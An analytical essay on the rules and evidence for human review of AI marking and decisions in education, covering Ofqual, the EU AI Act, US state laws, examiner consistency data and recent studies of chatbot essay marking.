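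"Sole or primary" is a stricter test than "sole". Suppose a history teacher pastes thirty essays into a chatbot, glances at each essay next to its suggested mark, and changes two marks. She could say the chatbot wasn't the sole marker because she looked at every essay, but it was almost certainly the primary one. If she had marked all thirty herself and then used the chatbot to find essays worth a second look, she would pass both tests. Ofqual's definition of an assessor seems to require something like the second approach, because an assessor has to judge what the student has shown and can't do that from a suggested mark.

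As a second check, Ofqual's conditions require the awarding organisation to scrutinise schools' marking periodically and correct it where appropriate. But the organisation is looking for marks that depart from the required standard, so it might not detect that a teacher had copied a chatbot's marks without reading the work if those marks were about right.

Ofqual's rules on suspected cheating are looser. Its advice note *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (April 2026) covers the risk that students will misuse AI. According to Digital Watch's *England’s Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications*, the note recommends treating detection tools as evidence and not as the sole determinant of a case, because they produce both false positives and false negatives. The note creates no new requirements. Ofqual's statutory guidance has more force because awarding organisations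 must consider it, but only Ofqual's conditions are binding. Ofqual's *Guidance on designing and developing accessible assessments* explains that an organisation with a good reason may meet those conditions in a different way from the one in the guidance.

### Which uses the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act does not forbid AI to mark an exam alone. It instead classes some systems as high-risk and places duties on the "providers" that supply them and the "deployers" that use them. Point 3 of Annex III lists four uses in education and vocational training:

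- deciding who gets access or admission to an institution, or assigning people to institutions;
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when those outcomes steer a student's learning;
- assessing the level of education that someone will receive or be able to access;
- monitoring students during tests and detecting prohibited behaviour.

An essay-marking program falls under the second use and webcam proctoring under the fourth. The engineering student's early-warning system is harder to classify. When it recommends standard mathematics, it arguably assesses the level of education he will receive, but if it only predicted failure so that an adviser could offer tutoring, it wouldn't fit neatly into any of the four.

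It is also unclear whether the Act covers AI detectors. A program that checks a take-home essay for machine-written text isn't monitoring anyone during a test, so its supplier could argue that the Act doesn't list it. But a university that lowered a student's mark because of the result would find it harder to deny that the program had helped evaluate her work. Point 3 doesn't mention software that scans students' documents for signs of distress.

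Whether the Act lists a system as high-risk usually depends on what its provider intends it for, and companies don't sell general chatbots specifically for marking. But under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of such a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. A school that officially adopted a general chatbot to mark its exams might therefore have to do the testing and technical documentation that the Act normally requires from a software company.

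Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve something a person has already finished, detect patterns in earlier human decisions, or prepare for an assessment. A system that detects patterns must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. The Act's preamble gives the example of a program that compares a teacher's finished marks with her usual pattern and flags possible inconsistencies. Bauckham told MPs that AI could do much the same for examiners in England.

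The exemption for preparatory tasks covers things like indexing or translating files. A program that finds the medical certificates in a student's file before a progression board meets might qualify. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. If the program also estimated how likely each student was to pass next year, it would lose the exemption, even if the estimate was only preliminary. Without this rule, any vendor of a prediction system could claim the exemption by saying that its scores only helped prepare for a human decision.

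### What oversight means under the Act

Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. A proctoring company might meet these requirements by showing the invigilator the video behind each flag, explaining which conditions cause false alarms, and letting her dismiss the flag.

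Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A university would breach this if it gave the proctoring flags to a temporary worker who had never learned how poor lighting affects the software and who had to forward every flag to the disciplinary office. The university must also monitor the system and tell students that it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Public institutions, and private ones that provide public services, must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use a system and describe how oversight will work. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation in some cases.

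Neither article clearly requires a person to look at every case. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the Act generally requires two people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 14 has no equivalent for education. An exam board could probably let software mark every script while trained staff monitored the results, examined a sample and stepped in when something looked wrong.

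That arrangement could still violate the GDPR. The AI Act requires an institution to have capable people oversee the system, and the GDPR may also require one of them to consider the individual student.

The oversight duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed this to 2 December 2027. Even then, the duties will not cover a system already on the market unless its design changes significantly. If such a system is intended for public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a design change. A state school that buys a marking program in 2026 may therefore have several years before the Act requires it to assign someone to oversee the program, although data protection law applies throughout.

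### Final decisions at American universities

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions about students, so much depends on states and institutions. Special education is a partial exception. Federal law requires a team that includes the child's parents and teachers to write the plan for a child with a disability. It also forbids schools from using any single measure as the only criterion for deciding whether a child has a disability or which programme suits the child. Congress did not write this rule with AI in mind, but a school that relied on a computer program's score alone would break it. New York City's limits on AI in special education plans therefore apply to a process that already had to involve people.

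Arkansas has one of the clearest rules. The University of Arkansas System's *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision Tool*, a December 2025 policy that implements a state law from the same year, applies when AI assists in a decision. An authorised employee "must make all final decisions regardless of the recommendation" of the software. Campuses that use such tools must also train all employees to use them appropriately. An admissions office in Arkansas can let software rank applicants, but an employee must decide whom to admit.

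Arkansas's policy doesn't say what the employee must review before deciding. If she approved the software's whole list of rejections at once, she would arguably have made the final decisions, but the ICO would not regard that as meaningful involvement. The policy also doesn't apply to the use of AI by students and faculty "in the academic context", so it would seem not to cover a lecturer who let a chatbot mark her students' essays. Arkansas thus leaves grading, the decision that most often affects students, to its academics, while New York City's limits cover it.

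*Inventory of Automated Decision-Making Software for the Classroom*, a proposed Academic Senate resolution at CSU Bakersfield in California, would require even less. Faculty would have to disclose automated systems that affect grades, academic standing, discipline or access to services. The IT department would assess the systems and add them to an inventory, but nobody would have to review a decision about a student. The resolution's examples include programs that grade essays without an instructor's review, proctoring that automatically reports students, predictions that label students "at risk", and algorithms that determine progression or dismissal. Its text records no approval date.

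An inventory is still useful, because a university can't organise the review of systems it doesn't know about. According to the resolution, state law requires the California State University to report its high-risk systems every year. The resolution also identifies gaps where staff buy AI tools themselves or where a grading platform contains one. But it covers only systems that the university has adopted or supports centrally, and it exempts software that individual faculty members choose for their own courses. The university would presumably still not know about many of the tools that staff buy themselves.

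Both universities defer to academics in this way, and the Bakersfield resolution explicitly appeals to academic freedom. Ofqual's rule, by contrast, also applies to work marked by teachers. The difference makes some sense, since an A-level has to mean the same thing whoever marked the coursework, while professors have always had more freedom over the grades in their own courses. But that freedom may not help a student whose professor relies on a chatbot.

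### Review on request in Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024. It covered, among other things, decisions with a significant effect on "education enrollment or an education opportunity". The law would have let someone who received an adverse decision correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Before it took effect, the legislature postponed it to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. Under the new law, a person can still seek human review after an adverse outcome.

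California's main rules on automated decisions come from its privacy regulator, and businesses that already use automated decision-making technology must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover decisions about admission to academic and vocational programmes, the award of degrees and other credentials, suspension and expulsion. The list does not include ordinary essay marks. The rules apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved in a decision, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

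This is close to the ICO's test, but it protects far fewer students. The underlying privacy law covers for-profit businesses that are large or handle a lot of personal data, so a big commercial college may have to comply, while the state's public schools and universities do not. A covered college must generally let people opt out of the automated decision. One exception is when the college lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result.

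Britain's new rules also rely mainly on review at the student's request. This takes much less work than reviewing every case, since most students with an acceptable result will never object, but an error stands unless the student notices it.

### The rules compared

The dates in the last column are those on which the duties start to apply, where they do not apply already.

| Rule | Who reviews | What they review | When | Power | Does it bind? |
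| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ofqual's conditions | A human assessor | Marks in regulated qualifications in England | During marking | Judges the work; AI can't be the sole marker | Yes, on awarding organisations |
| JCQ's advice on coursework | The teacher | Coursework marked with the help of AI | During marking | Remains the primary marker | Advice, but Ofqual's sole-marker rule binds |
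| Ofqual's note on malpractice | Whoever investigates | Results from AI detectors | Before a finding | Weighs the result with other evidence | Advice only |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent, trained staff with authority | The four listed education uses | While the system is in use, with no set check on each case | Can ignore or reverse an output, or stop the system | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
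| University of Arkansas System | An authorised employee | Admissions and other administrative decisions, not academic use | Before the decision is final | Makes the final decision | Yes, on its campuses |
| CSU Bakersfield | IT staff, who assess the system and not the student's case | Systems that the university adopts or supports | When faculty disclose them | Adds them to an inventory | Only if approved |
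| Colorado's 2026 law | A human reviewer | Adverse decisions about educational opportunities | Afterwards, if the person asks | Can reconsider the decision | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
| California's privacy regulations | A human reviewer, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | Admission, credentials, suspension and expulsion at covered businesses | Afterwards, if the person appeals | Can overturn the decision | Yes, by 1 January 2027 |

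## The arguments for human review and the objections

The rules on human review draw on at least five arguments. Regulators often give several of them together, but evidence against one may not weaken another.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors | Systems make mistakes that harm students. A person who checks the output will correct more mistakes than she adds. | A person should check the output before it takes effect. |
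| Circumstances | Some facts that ought to affect a decision are not in the data. A person can find them out and weigh them. | A person should be free to decide differently from the system. |
| Responsibility | Someone must be able to give reasons for a decision and answer for it if it was wrong. Software can't do either. | A person must take responsibility for the decision. |
| Judgement | A student is owed judgement by someone who can understand her work or her situation. Software doesn't understand them. | A person must judge, even if software would be right more often. |
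| Trust | Qualifications have value only if people trust them. That trust depends on human judgement. | Exam boards should keep human markers. |

If human review did not improve decisions, the argument from errors would fail, and so would most of the argument from circumstances. The arguments about responsibility, judgement and trust could still hold.

### Catching errors and adding context

An adviser who asked the engineering student about his missing lab sessions would have found the mistake in his record. The main objection to relying on human review is that people may be worse at checking work than at doing it. Williamson notes that the risk is greatest when most of the material is correct and the checker can skip the thinking that the original task required. An examiner who marks an essay from scratch has to read it and form a view, but one who starts with a suggested mark of 14 out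 of 20 only has to decide that 14 looks about right.

Reviewers also introduce errors. Suppose software gives the wrong mark to 50 scripts out of 1,000. A reviewer corrects 20 of them but also changes 30 marks that were right, so 60 scripts end up with the wrong mark. The reviewer's 50 overrides are therefore not proof of careful review.

Defenders of review can reply that these are reasons to design it better. The examiner could mark the essay before seeing the software's mark, or concentrate on the scripts where the software's confidence was lowest. The second option would not yet work reliably with language models, because their stated confidence can be misleading. I think this reply succeeds, but it only justifies review that demonstrably improves accuracy. A rule that only requires somebody to look at the decision may not do that.

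The argument from circumstances is that a human reviewer can consider information the system never had. A progression board might learn that the nursing student failed her module in the month her father died, and let her resit. But reviewers can also be swayed by an accent or a likeable manner, and students who explain their troubles well may do better than those too ashamed to mention them. A university could instead add bereavement to the data and apply the same rule to everyone.

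This would help with common problems, but nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter, and a university that tried would have to collect a lot of private information about students who were doing fine. Boards can limit favouritism by asking for evidence. So the argument is fairly strong for progression and wellbeing decisions but weak for exam marking, because examiners aren't supposed to know about a candidate's home life. It also depends on whether boards that hear such facts make better decisions than boards that don't. If they don't, the argument loses most of its force, though a test based only on the system's own data could miss the benefit of knowing about the bereavement.

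### How consistent human markers are

Whether machines should mark exams depends partly on how well people mark them. Ofqual reports that in 2025 students in England produced more than 17 million GCSE, AS and A-level scripts, and exam boards filled around 73,000 examiner contracts to mark them.

The most detailed evidence on examiners' consistency comes from Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira's *Marking consistency metrics*, a study of the 2017 exams that Ofqual published in November 2018. Exam boards monitor examiners who mark on screen by mixing in answers that senior examiners have already given what the boards call a "definitive" mark. These typically make up about 5% of the answers an examiner marks, and the examiner doesn't know which they are. The researchers had 16.4 million marks to compare, nearly all from this kind of monitoring.

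For each question they calculated the average difference from the definitive mark and how much the differences varied. They combined these results across questions to estimate how far a student's total would typically be from the definitive total. From this they worked out the probability that she would receive the definitive grade, the one the senior examiners' marks would have given her.

A student's chance of receiving the grade that matches her definitive total depends heavily on how close that total is to a grade boundary. Suppose a grade covers 20 marks, and examiners' totals are normally distributed around the definitive total with a standard deviation of 6 marks. A student whose definitive total is in the middle of the grade has about a 90% chance of receiving that grade. If her total is only 2 marks above the lower boundary, the chance falls to about 63%.

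Grades for whole qualifications are more reliable than grades for single papers because a harsh mark on one question often offsets a generous mark on another. If the marking error on each of four papers has a standard deviation of 3 marks and the errors are independent, the standard deviation for the total only doubles, to 6 marks, while the grade boundaries are about four times as far apart.

The table gives the available figures by subject. The single-paper figures come from an earlier Ofqual study reported in Tes' *Markers disagree with ‘correct’ grades on half of English literature exam papers*. The GCSE English figure is based on the 39% chance of a different grade given in Dân trí's *Gần 40.000 học sinh Anh đối mặt nguy cơ thi lại*, a Vietnamese news report on British exam results.

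| Subject | Covers | Probability of the definitive grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (highest in the 2018 study) | Whole qualification | 0.96 |
| GCSE English | Whole qualification | About 0.61 |
| English language and literature (lowest in the 2018 study) | Whole qualification | 0.52 |
| French | Single paper | About 0.95 |
| Physics | Single paper | About 0.85 |
| English literature | Single paper | Just over 0.50 |

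Critics have summarised the 2018 study more bluntly, as in *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, a post from the higher education think tank HEPI. "Wrong" is too strong, because an essay may deserve either 14 or 15 but the exam boards record only one definitive mark. Rhead and colleagues point out that counting other legitimate marks would raise the probabilities. But they assumed that computers had marked the multiple-choice questions perfectly, and some examiners may have remembered the monitoring answers, which would make marking look more consistent than it was.

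In every qualification, the probability of receiving the definitive grade or one next to it was above 0.95. As Tes observes, this is little comfort to a student who needs a 4 in GCSE English and gets a 3, although other students get a 4 when they arguably should have had a 3. Marking consistency in England doesn't seem unusual. On six-mark questions, examiners there matched the definitive mark about as often as markers in studies from other countries, where exact agreement ranged from 46% to 75%.

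Newer evidence is limited. Ofqual has published these probabilities by subject only once, according to SecEd's *Exam marking consistency*, an article by Dennis Sherwood, a consultant who has long criticised exam grading. More recently, The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* reported that many thousands of students might have passed if senior examiners had awarded their grades. Dân trí puts the number at about 39,000 students who got a grade 3 in English and might have got a 4. But this analysis applied Ofqual's existing probabilities to a later year's results, so we can't use it to judge whether marking has improved since 2017.

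Requests for review provide more recent data, but about an unrepresentative group. Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?* reports that reviewers found a marking error in 38.8% of the 513,045 exam components they checked after the summer 2025 exams. Students and schools presumably challenge the marks that look most doubtful, so the rate for all scripts is probably much lower. Tes reports that they challenged only 4.6% of grades that year, and nobody knows how many errors remain in the rest.

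### The case for consistent automation

One objection to requiring a person to review every mark is that it reintroduces the inconsistency that software removes. Suppose two students write equally good history essays. A generous examiner gives one a B, and a strict examiner, marking late on a Sunday, gives the other a C. Neither student finds out. Examiners also have prejudices, for example about handwriting or phrasing, that they may not notice. A fixed rule or a trained predictor would give both essays the same mark. The exam board could test the software on thousands of old scripts beforehand and correct a fault once for everybody, instead of retraining thousands of examiners. It could then spend some of the money it saved on letting students appeal to a senior examiner.

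Some legal scholars make a similar case about automated decisions in general. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist on human involvement most when the stakes are highest, despite evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), Aziz Huq considered the possible justifications for a right to a human decision and found each inadequate. He would replace that right with a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

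The best objection is that a consistent system also repeats its mistakes. If an examiner is 2 marks too harsh on one paper, a different examiner may be generous on the next. A program that is 2 marks too harsh on a certain style of writing will take 8 marks over four papers from a student who writes that way.

Something like this happened with IELTS, an English test that people take for visas and university entrance. A program marked the on-screen listening and reading papers by comparing candidates' words with answers that experts had set. It marked 93,865 responses incorrectly between August 2023 and September 2025, and the exam board, Cambridge English, didn't notice for two years. The errors gave 62,794 people wrong results for those papers, and 21,717 of them also needed their overall score corrected, nearly always upwards. In June 2026, Ofqual fined Cambridge English £875,000 for the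 errors.

Supporters of automation could fairly cite the same case. People took 7.7 million tests in that period, so wrong results were rare, although missing-word questions are much easier to mark than essays. Once Cambridge English found the fault, it could also identify the affected candidates and correct their results. No exam board could do that for everyone who got a strict examiner in 2017. But the case does show that a consistent system needs someone to check constantly for errors, because candidates' complaints may not reveal them.

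Supporters of automation also need a much better appeals system than England has now. Most students never challenge a grade, and Ofqual tells exam boards not to replace one legitimate mark with another, so the present system wouldn't help a student whose essay could reasonably have received either mark. People would still have to hear the appeals, so much of the disagreement is about when a person should review a decision and for which students.

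The case for automation is strong where questions have a narrow range of right answers and the exam board monitors the program properly. For essays, the case depends on how accurate AI marking is. It is also weaker for language models, because their marks can vary between runs.

### Who answers for the decision

A university has to be able to tell a student why it withdrew her, and somebody has to be accountable if the reasons were bad. Universities usually ensure this by having a member of staff approve the decision.

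But a person who approves a decision may not know the reasons for it. *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, discusses a plan in Nevada to use AI in appeals over unemployment benefits. The tool would draft a recommendation from the hearing transcripts and the evidence, and a human referee would review it and sign it if he agreed. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who spends five minutes on a case can sign the reasons, but he might struggle to defend them if the claimant asked about a document in the evidence.

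Institutions can also take responsibility without reviewing every case. Cambridge English paid the fine and corrected the faulty IELTS results, although no examiner had approved the marks one by one. This seems to me a serious problem for the view that responsibility requires a reviewer for each decision.

The best reply is that a fine doesn't give the student an explanation. If a board withdraws a student from her course, she can reasonably expect someone to explain why, and a person who has considered her case can do that. For one mark on a short-answer paper, it may be enough that a named person at the exam board is responsible for the system and can have the answer re-marked. The argument from responsibility doesn't depend on reviewers being more accurate than software, but in many cases it supports something less than individual review.

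### Judgement by a person

Some people would object to an automated score on their essay even if it were correct, because they wrote the essay for a reader and the software can't understand it. Bennett and Zhang, two assessment researchers whom Williamson quotes, give this as the main reason to keep human raters unless there is broad evidence that automated scores are valid on their own. They also wonder how students would write if they knew their audience couldn't understand them.

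An obvious objection is that students mainly want the right grade. An A-level candidate never meets her examiner, who may spend just a few minutes on her paper, and she usually sees only a numerical mark. If he makes a mistake and she loses her university place, it's not clear why she should feel more respected than if a program had marked her correctly.

One reply is that examiners collectively maintain standards, which software trained on their marks doesn't do. Williamson describes marking in these exams as a values-based activity, in which examiners draw on a shared and changing sense of what good work in their subject looks like. A program trained on the marks of 2026 would still apply the standards of 2026 several years later. And if teachers stopped working as examiners, schools would lose some of their understanding of those standards. But these are worries about consequences, and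 they don't show that each student is owed a human reader. An exam board could address them by having people mark a large sample every year.

Whether a student is owed a human judgment is a moral question that accuracy figures can't settle. I find the claim convincing for a student who faces expulsion, but hardly at all for one who gave a one-word answer such as "oxygen". Where the claim does hold, a quick check wouldn't meet the obligation even if every mark was right, because someone who glances at a suggested mark and clicks "accept" hasn't judged the student's work.

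### Trust and what students regard as fair

Ofqual's argument from trust is more practical. According to *Using AI in marking* (2026), students currently expect their exams to be marked by trained examiners who understand the subject. If employers stopped trusting A-levels because machines had marked them, students would suffer even if the marking was excellent.

But people's trust may not reflect how good the marking is. Many people who trust examiners probably don't know that the chance of receiving the definitive grade can be as low as 0.52. The public's preference for human decisions may also fade in time, as The Regulatory Review suggests. So this argument supports gradual change more than a permanent requirement of human review. It might also fail if people discovered that review was a formality, since those who had trusted the reviewers might feel deceived.

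The evidence on what students regard as fair is indirect. The protests over England's 2020 grades suggest that students dislike having an algorithm decide, but the model had lowered many of their grades, so they had good reason to object whatever they thought of algorithms. A better test would be whether students whose grades the model had raised also objected.

Paul Newton, an assessment researcher whose work Williamson discusses, argues that the public tolerates random error more than bias. He thinks people accept exams as an alternative to handing out opportunities through bribery or family connections, and that prejudice undermines this acceptance in a way that bad luck with an examiner doesn't. If he is right, students might prefer examiners who make many scattered mistakes to a program that makes fewer mistakes, mostly against one group. Williamson also reports that attitudes to AI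 vary with the context, its perceived usefulness and the risks, so a student's views on chatbots in general may not predict her views on AI exam marking.

Survey results also depend on which answers are offered. Samantha Booth's *Ofqual: We won't let robot markers take over* reports on research about sitting exams on computers, rather than about who marks them. Only one in five students and parents wanted all GCSEs on a computer, while 48% of students and 54% of parents preferred a mixture. If a survey on marking offered "AI with a human check", many people would probably choose that middle option too, but their answers would not show whether they wanted the human to read every script or one in a hundred.

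The wording of a survey question can also influence the answer. "Should a computer decide your future?" encourages people to say no, while "Would you accept AI marking if it made fewer mistakes and you could appeal to a person?" encourages them to say yes by assuming that AI is more accurate and that the appeal works. A fairer survey would give the error rates for both AI and human decisions, explain who hears the appeal, and ask about a particular decision, such as a GCSE grade or a withdrawal from university.

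### A more accurate marker that no one can explain

Imagine a system that marks history essays. The average examiner gives 100 in every 1,000 students a grade that a panel of senior examiners would unanimously reject. The system gives such a grade to only 60, but nobody can explain why it makes the mistakes it does. Should an exam board let it mark alone?

If an automated system gives 60 of every 1,000 students a wrong grade and an average examiner gives 100 a wrong grade, the system should be preferred on accuracy alone. Adding the examiner as a reviewer could easily increase the number of wrong grades. If her grade prevailed whenever the two disagreed, the number would return to 100. She would have to know when to defer to the system, and without an explanation of its grade, she has only the essay to help her decide.

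One objection to automated marking is that a mark nobody can explain is unacceptable, however accurate the system is. Zerilli and colleagues, whose argument Williamson summarises, think this holds AI to an unrealistically high standard, because examiners can't fully explain their own marks either. Maclure responds that this argument compares the machine with an isolated human mind. Examiners work within a system of training, shared mark schemes and monitoring that is meant to catch individual failings. Adams adds that we share social norms with other people, which makes their decisions easier to understand even when they can't explain them.

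Maclure and Adams are right that the comparison should be between whole systems. But an exam board could add some of the same protections to machine marking, for example by regularly slipping in essays that senior examiners had already marked. It couldn't easily predict when the machine would fail, though. Williamson points out that without further investigation nobody could tell whether an opaque system had marked a response on its first half and ignored the rest. A system that did this might have a good record until an exam included a question that students tended to answer in their final paragraph.

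It also matters who gets the 60 wrong grades. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 students grew up speaking another language, and 40 of the wrong grades go to them. Their error rate is 40%, compared with about 2% for everyone else. If examiners' mistakes are spread evenly, these students' error rate under examiners would be 10%, so the system is four times worse for them even though it is more accurate overall. The board could discover this by comparing results between groups, even if it never learned the cause, and it should refuse to use the system until somebody fixes the problem.

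If the errors were scattered and the board kept testing for new ones, I think it would be hard to justify keeping the average examiner as the sole marker. The board should still let any student have a senior examiner read her essay without seeing the system's mark. That examiner wouldn't need to explain the system's mark, because she could replace it with her own and give her reasons. This wouldn't satisfy someone who believes that every student is owed a human reader, and it wouldn't help a student with a wrong grade who never asked for a review.

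## Human review of AI marking

An exam board that wants to use AI in marking has to decide which scripts an examiner will also read, whether the examiner will see the AI's mark first, and which mark counts if the two differ. Each choice leaves some mistakes that nobody is likely to notice.

### Who reads which scripts

In the most cautious arrangement, an examiner marks every script and the AI only checks her work. If its mark differs from hers by more than a set amount, the script goes to a second examiner. This can catch slips, such as a missed page. A run of large differences may also show that an examiner has become too harsh, and Williamson suggests the board could then send her for more training. The check fails when the examiner and the AI make the same mistake.

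A board can also have the examiner and the AI mark separately, then average their marks. A large gap again brings in another person. The AI's mark can't anchor the examiner because she hasn't seen it, and averaging reduces the effect of a careless slip. But half of any consistent error in the AI's marks carries into every grade. In another version, the AI might mark spelling and grammar while a person marks the argument. Williamson warns that a badly designed split could reward the same quality twice.

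If the AI marks first and a person reviews every script, she has a chance to correct its mistakes, although seeing the AI's mark may pull her own towards it. She also needs to see the original script. Students in England write most exam answers by hand, so software has to transcribe them before it can mark them. When transcribing, language models sometimes replace an unusual word with a common one or "correct" a student's error, so a reviewer who reads only the transcript may mark an answer the student didn't write.

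Having people review every script saves little or no work, so boards are more likely to want them to read only some. Reviewers could read the scripts where the software's confidence is lowest, a random sample, or only those where a student appeals. The table compares these options for an invented exam with 1,000 scripts. The AI gives 50 of them a seriously wrong mark, 30 too low and 20 too high. Of these 50 scripts, 20 are among the 100 marked with the lowest confidence. Forty students appeal, including 6 of the 30 whose marks are too low and none of the 20 whose marks are too high.

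| Scripts a person reads | Number read | Wrong marks among them | Wrong marks nobody reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 0 |
| The 100 with the lowest confidence | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| A random 100 | 100 | About 5 | About 45 |
| The 100 with the lowest confidence and a random 90 of the rest | 190 | About 23 | About 27 |
| Appeals | 40 | 6 | 44 |

Checking the random sample corrects few marks, but it lets the board estimate how many are wrong. Five wrong marks in a sample of 100 suggest about 50 in 1,000, though with such a small sample the true number could easily be 20 or 100. The board can't get this estimate from the low-confidence scripts, which are unusually difficult, or from appeals, since students who receive too many marks have no reason to appeal.

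The board also has to decide what to do about the scripts nobody has read. Williamson asks whether people would have to mark every script again if a checker found an absurd mark that nobody could explain. Cambridge English could trace everyone affected by the IELTS fault, but a board that used a language model might be unable to tell which other scripts had the same problem.

If only some scripts go to human examiners, two similar essays could get different marks because a person marked one and software marked the other. If the software gives lower confidence scores to essays by students who grew up speaking another language, people will mark those students' work more often, which could help or harm them. In England, Ofqual's rule against using AI as the sole marker already prevents exam boards from having most scripts marked without a person reading them.

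### How well current models mark essays

*AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026 by the Cambridge-led OpRaise project, reports the largest recent test of general chatbot models on real university essays. 125 psychology students at three English universities volunteered 761 essays that examiners had marked between 2022 and 2025. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash with 27 versions of the instructions for each model, some with a full mark scheme and a warning not to bunch the marks together. They kept the best version for each model and combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

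The table compares the combined marks with the examiners'. British universities usually divide marks into five classes: First (70 and above), upper second or 2:1 (60–69), lower second or 2:2 (50–59), Third (40–49) and Fail. Weighted kappa works like ordinary kappa but counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| University | Essays | Same class | Average gap in marks | Weighted kappa |
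| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes AI marking as matching the class around half the time. That is the average of the three universities' percentages. Manchester Metropolitan supplied most of the essays, however, and the match across all 761 was only about 44%. Even that figure may be slightly high, because the researchers used 153 of the essays to choose the best instructions and then included those essays in the results.

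The researchers suspect that the models did best at Cambridge because marks there covered the narrowest range, which would make the right class easier to guess. But a narrow range usually makes a high kappa harder to achieve, and Cambridge had the highest kappa too, so something else probably contributed. All the Cambridge essays came from supervised exams, while those from Manchester Metropolitan were coursework. Whatever the cause, a university can't assume that a model that works well elsewhere will work for its own students.

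The models were much more consistent than chatbots are reputed to be. When the researchers had them re-mark 100 essays over five days, Gemini gave an identical mark 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. The models also agreed with each other more closely than with the examiners. This makes it risky to use one AI to check another, because two models with the same fault may agree on the wrong mark.

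One fault the models shared was that they gave higher marks for longer essays, more complex sentences and a wider vocabulary, although these features had almost no relationship with the examiners' marks. The effects were small, but students who learned about them could start writing to suit the software. Morley (2025), in *The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking*, considers this kind of exploitation and argues that human examiners have more potential to be trustworthy. Williamson also reports that marking programs built on BERT, an older language model, gave too much credit to nonsense essays in complex language, which an examiner who saw them would spot at once.

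The models' most serious fault was pulling marks towards the middle. On average, they gave several marks too few to essays that examiners had given 75, and several too many to those given 50. They agreed best with examiners in the upper 50s and low 60s. Depending on the model and university, the AI marks had between 47% and 82% of the spread of the human ones. Neither the warning about bunching nor the combination of three models solved this.

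*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, published in August 2026) found a stronger pull with older models. In this second study, ChatGPT4o and GPT5.1 Instant marked 50 first-year bioscience essays against seven criteria. In two versions of the test the models had only the mark scheme, and in the others they also saw some human marks, with or without the examiner's comments.

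The models' average marks ranged from 3.6 below the human average of 66.1 to 7.3 above it. Marks for individual essays differed much more, from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* mentions a gap of 40 marks for one essay, but that was on a single criterion, organisation. The researchers estimated that the AI would give about 66 to an essay with a human mark of 50, and about 67 to one with a human mark of 80.

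Part of this pull may come from the human marks. Only one academic marked each essay, so some of the essays at 80 probably had a generous marker and some of those at 50 a harsh one. A second examiner would also tend to give these essays less extreme marks. Luck also widens the range of human marks, so even a perfect marker might use a narrower one. But these effects seem too small to explain why a model would give a weak essay and an excellent one nearly the same mark. Kay and colleagues suggest that vague mark schemes contributed, since they may make it hard for a model to distinguish "excellent" from "outstanding". They also acknowledge that it would be better to compare the AI with marks agreed by several examiners.

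Models released since these tests may mark better. The type of question also matters. In *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared AI marking of structured physics questions, essays and scientific plots. They argue that the validity of AI marking depends on how far the marks can be tied to explicit criteria. A physics calculation usually has more such criteria than a psychology essay.

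### How a pull to the middle changes students' grades

In a hypothetical group of 100 students, the examiner's marks average 60. An AI ranks the essays in the same order as the examiner but moves every mark 40% of the way towards 60. An essay the examiner gave 75 is 15 marks above the average, so the AI keeps 60% of that distance, or 9 marks, and gives it 69.

| Examiner's mark | Students | AI's mark | Examiner's class | AI's class |
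| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 | 12 | 69 | First | 2:1 |
| 65 | 36 | 63 | 2:1 | 2:1 |
| 55 | 44 | 57 | 2:2 | 2:2 |
| 45 | 6 | 51 | Third | 2:2 |
| 35 | 2 | 45 | Fail | Third |

The AI gives a lower class to all 12 students who earned a First, and it passes both students the examiner failed. It still looks excellent on most of the usual measures. Its average mark is exactly right, its marks differ from the examiner's by only 2.9 on average, and it gives 80% of students the right class. These results are far better than those in the OpRaise study.

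Human review could easily miss this. If a reviewer checks ten random scripts, there is about a one in four chance that none of them deserves a First. If one does, a mark of 69 where she would have given 75 may look like an ordinary difference of opinion. The university would be more likely to find the problem if it sampled essays from the top and bottom of the range, or compared the number of Firsts with previous years.

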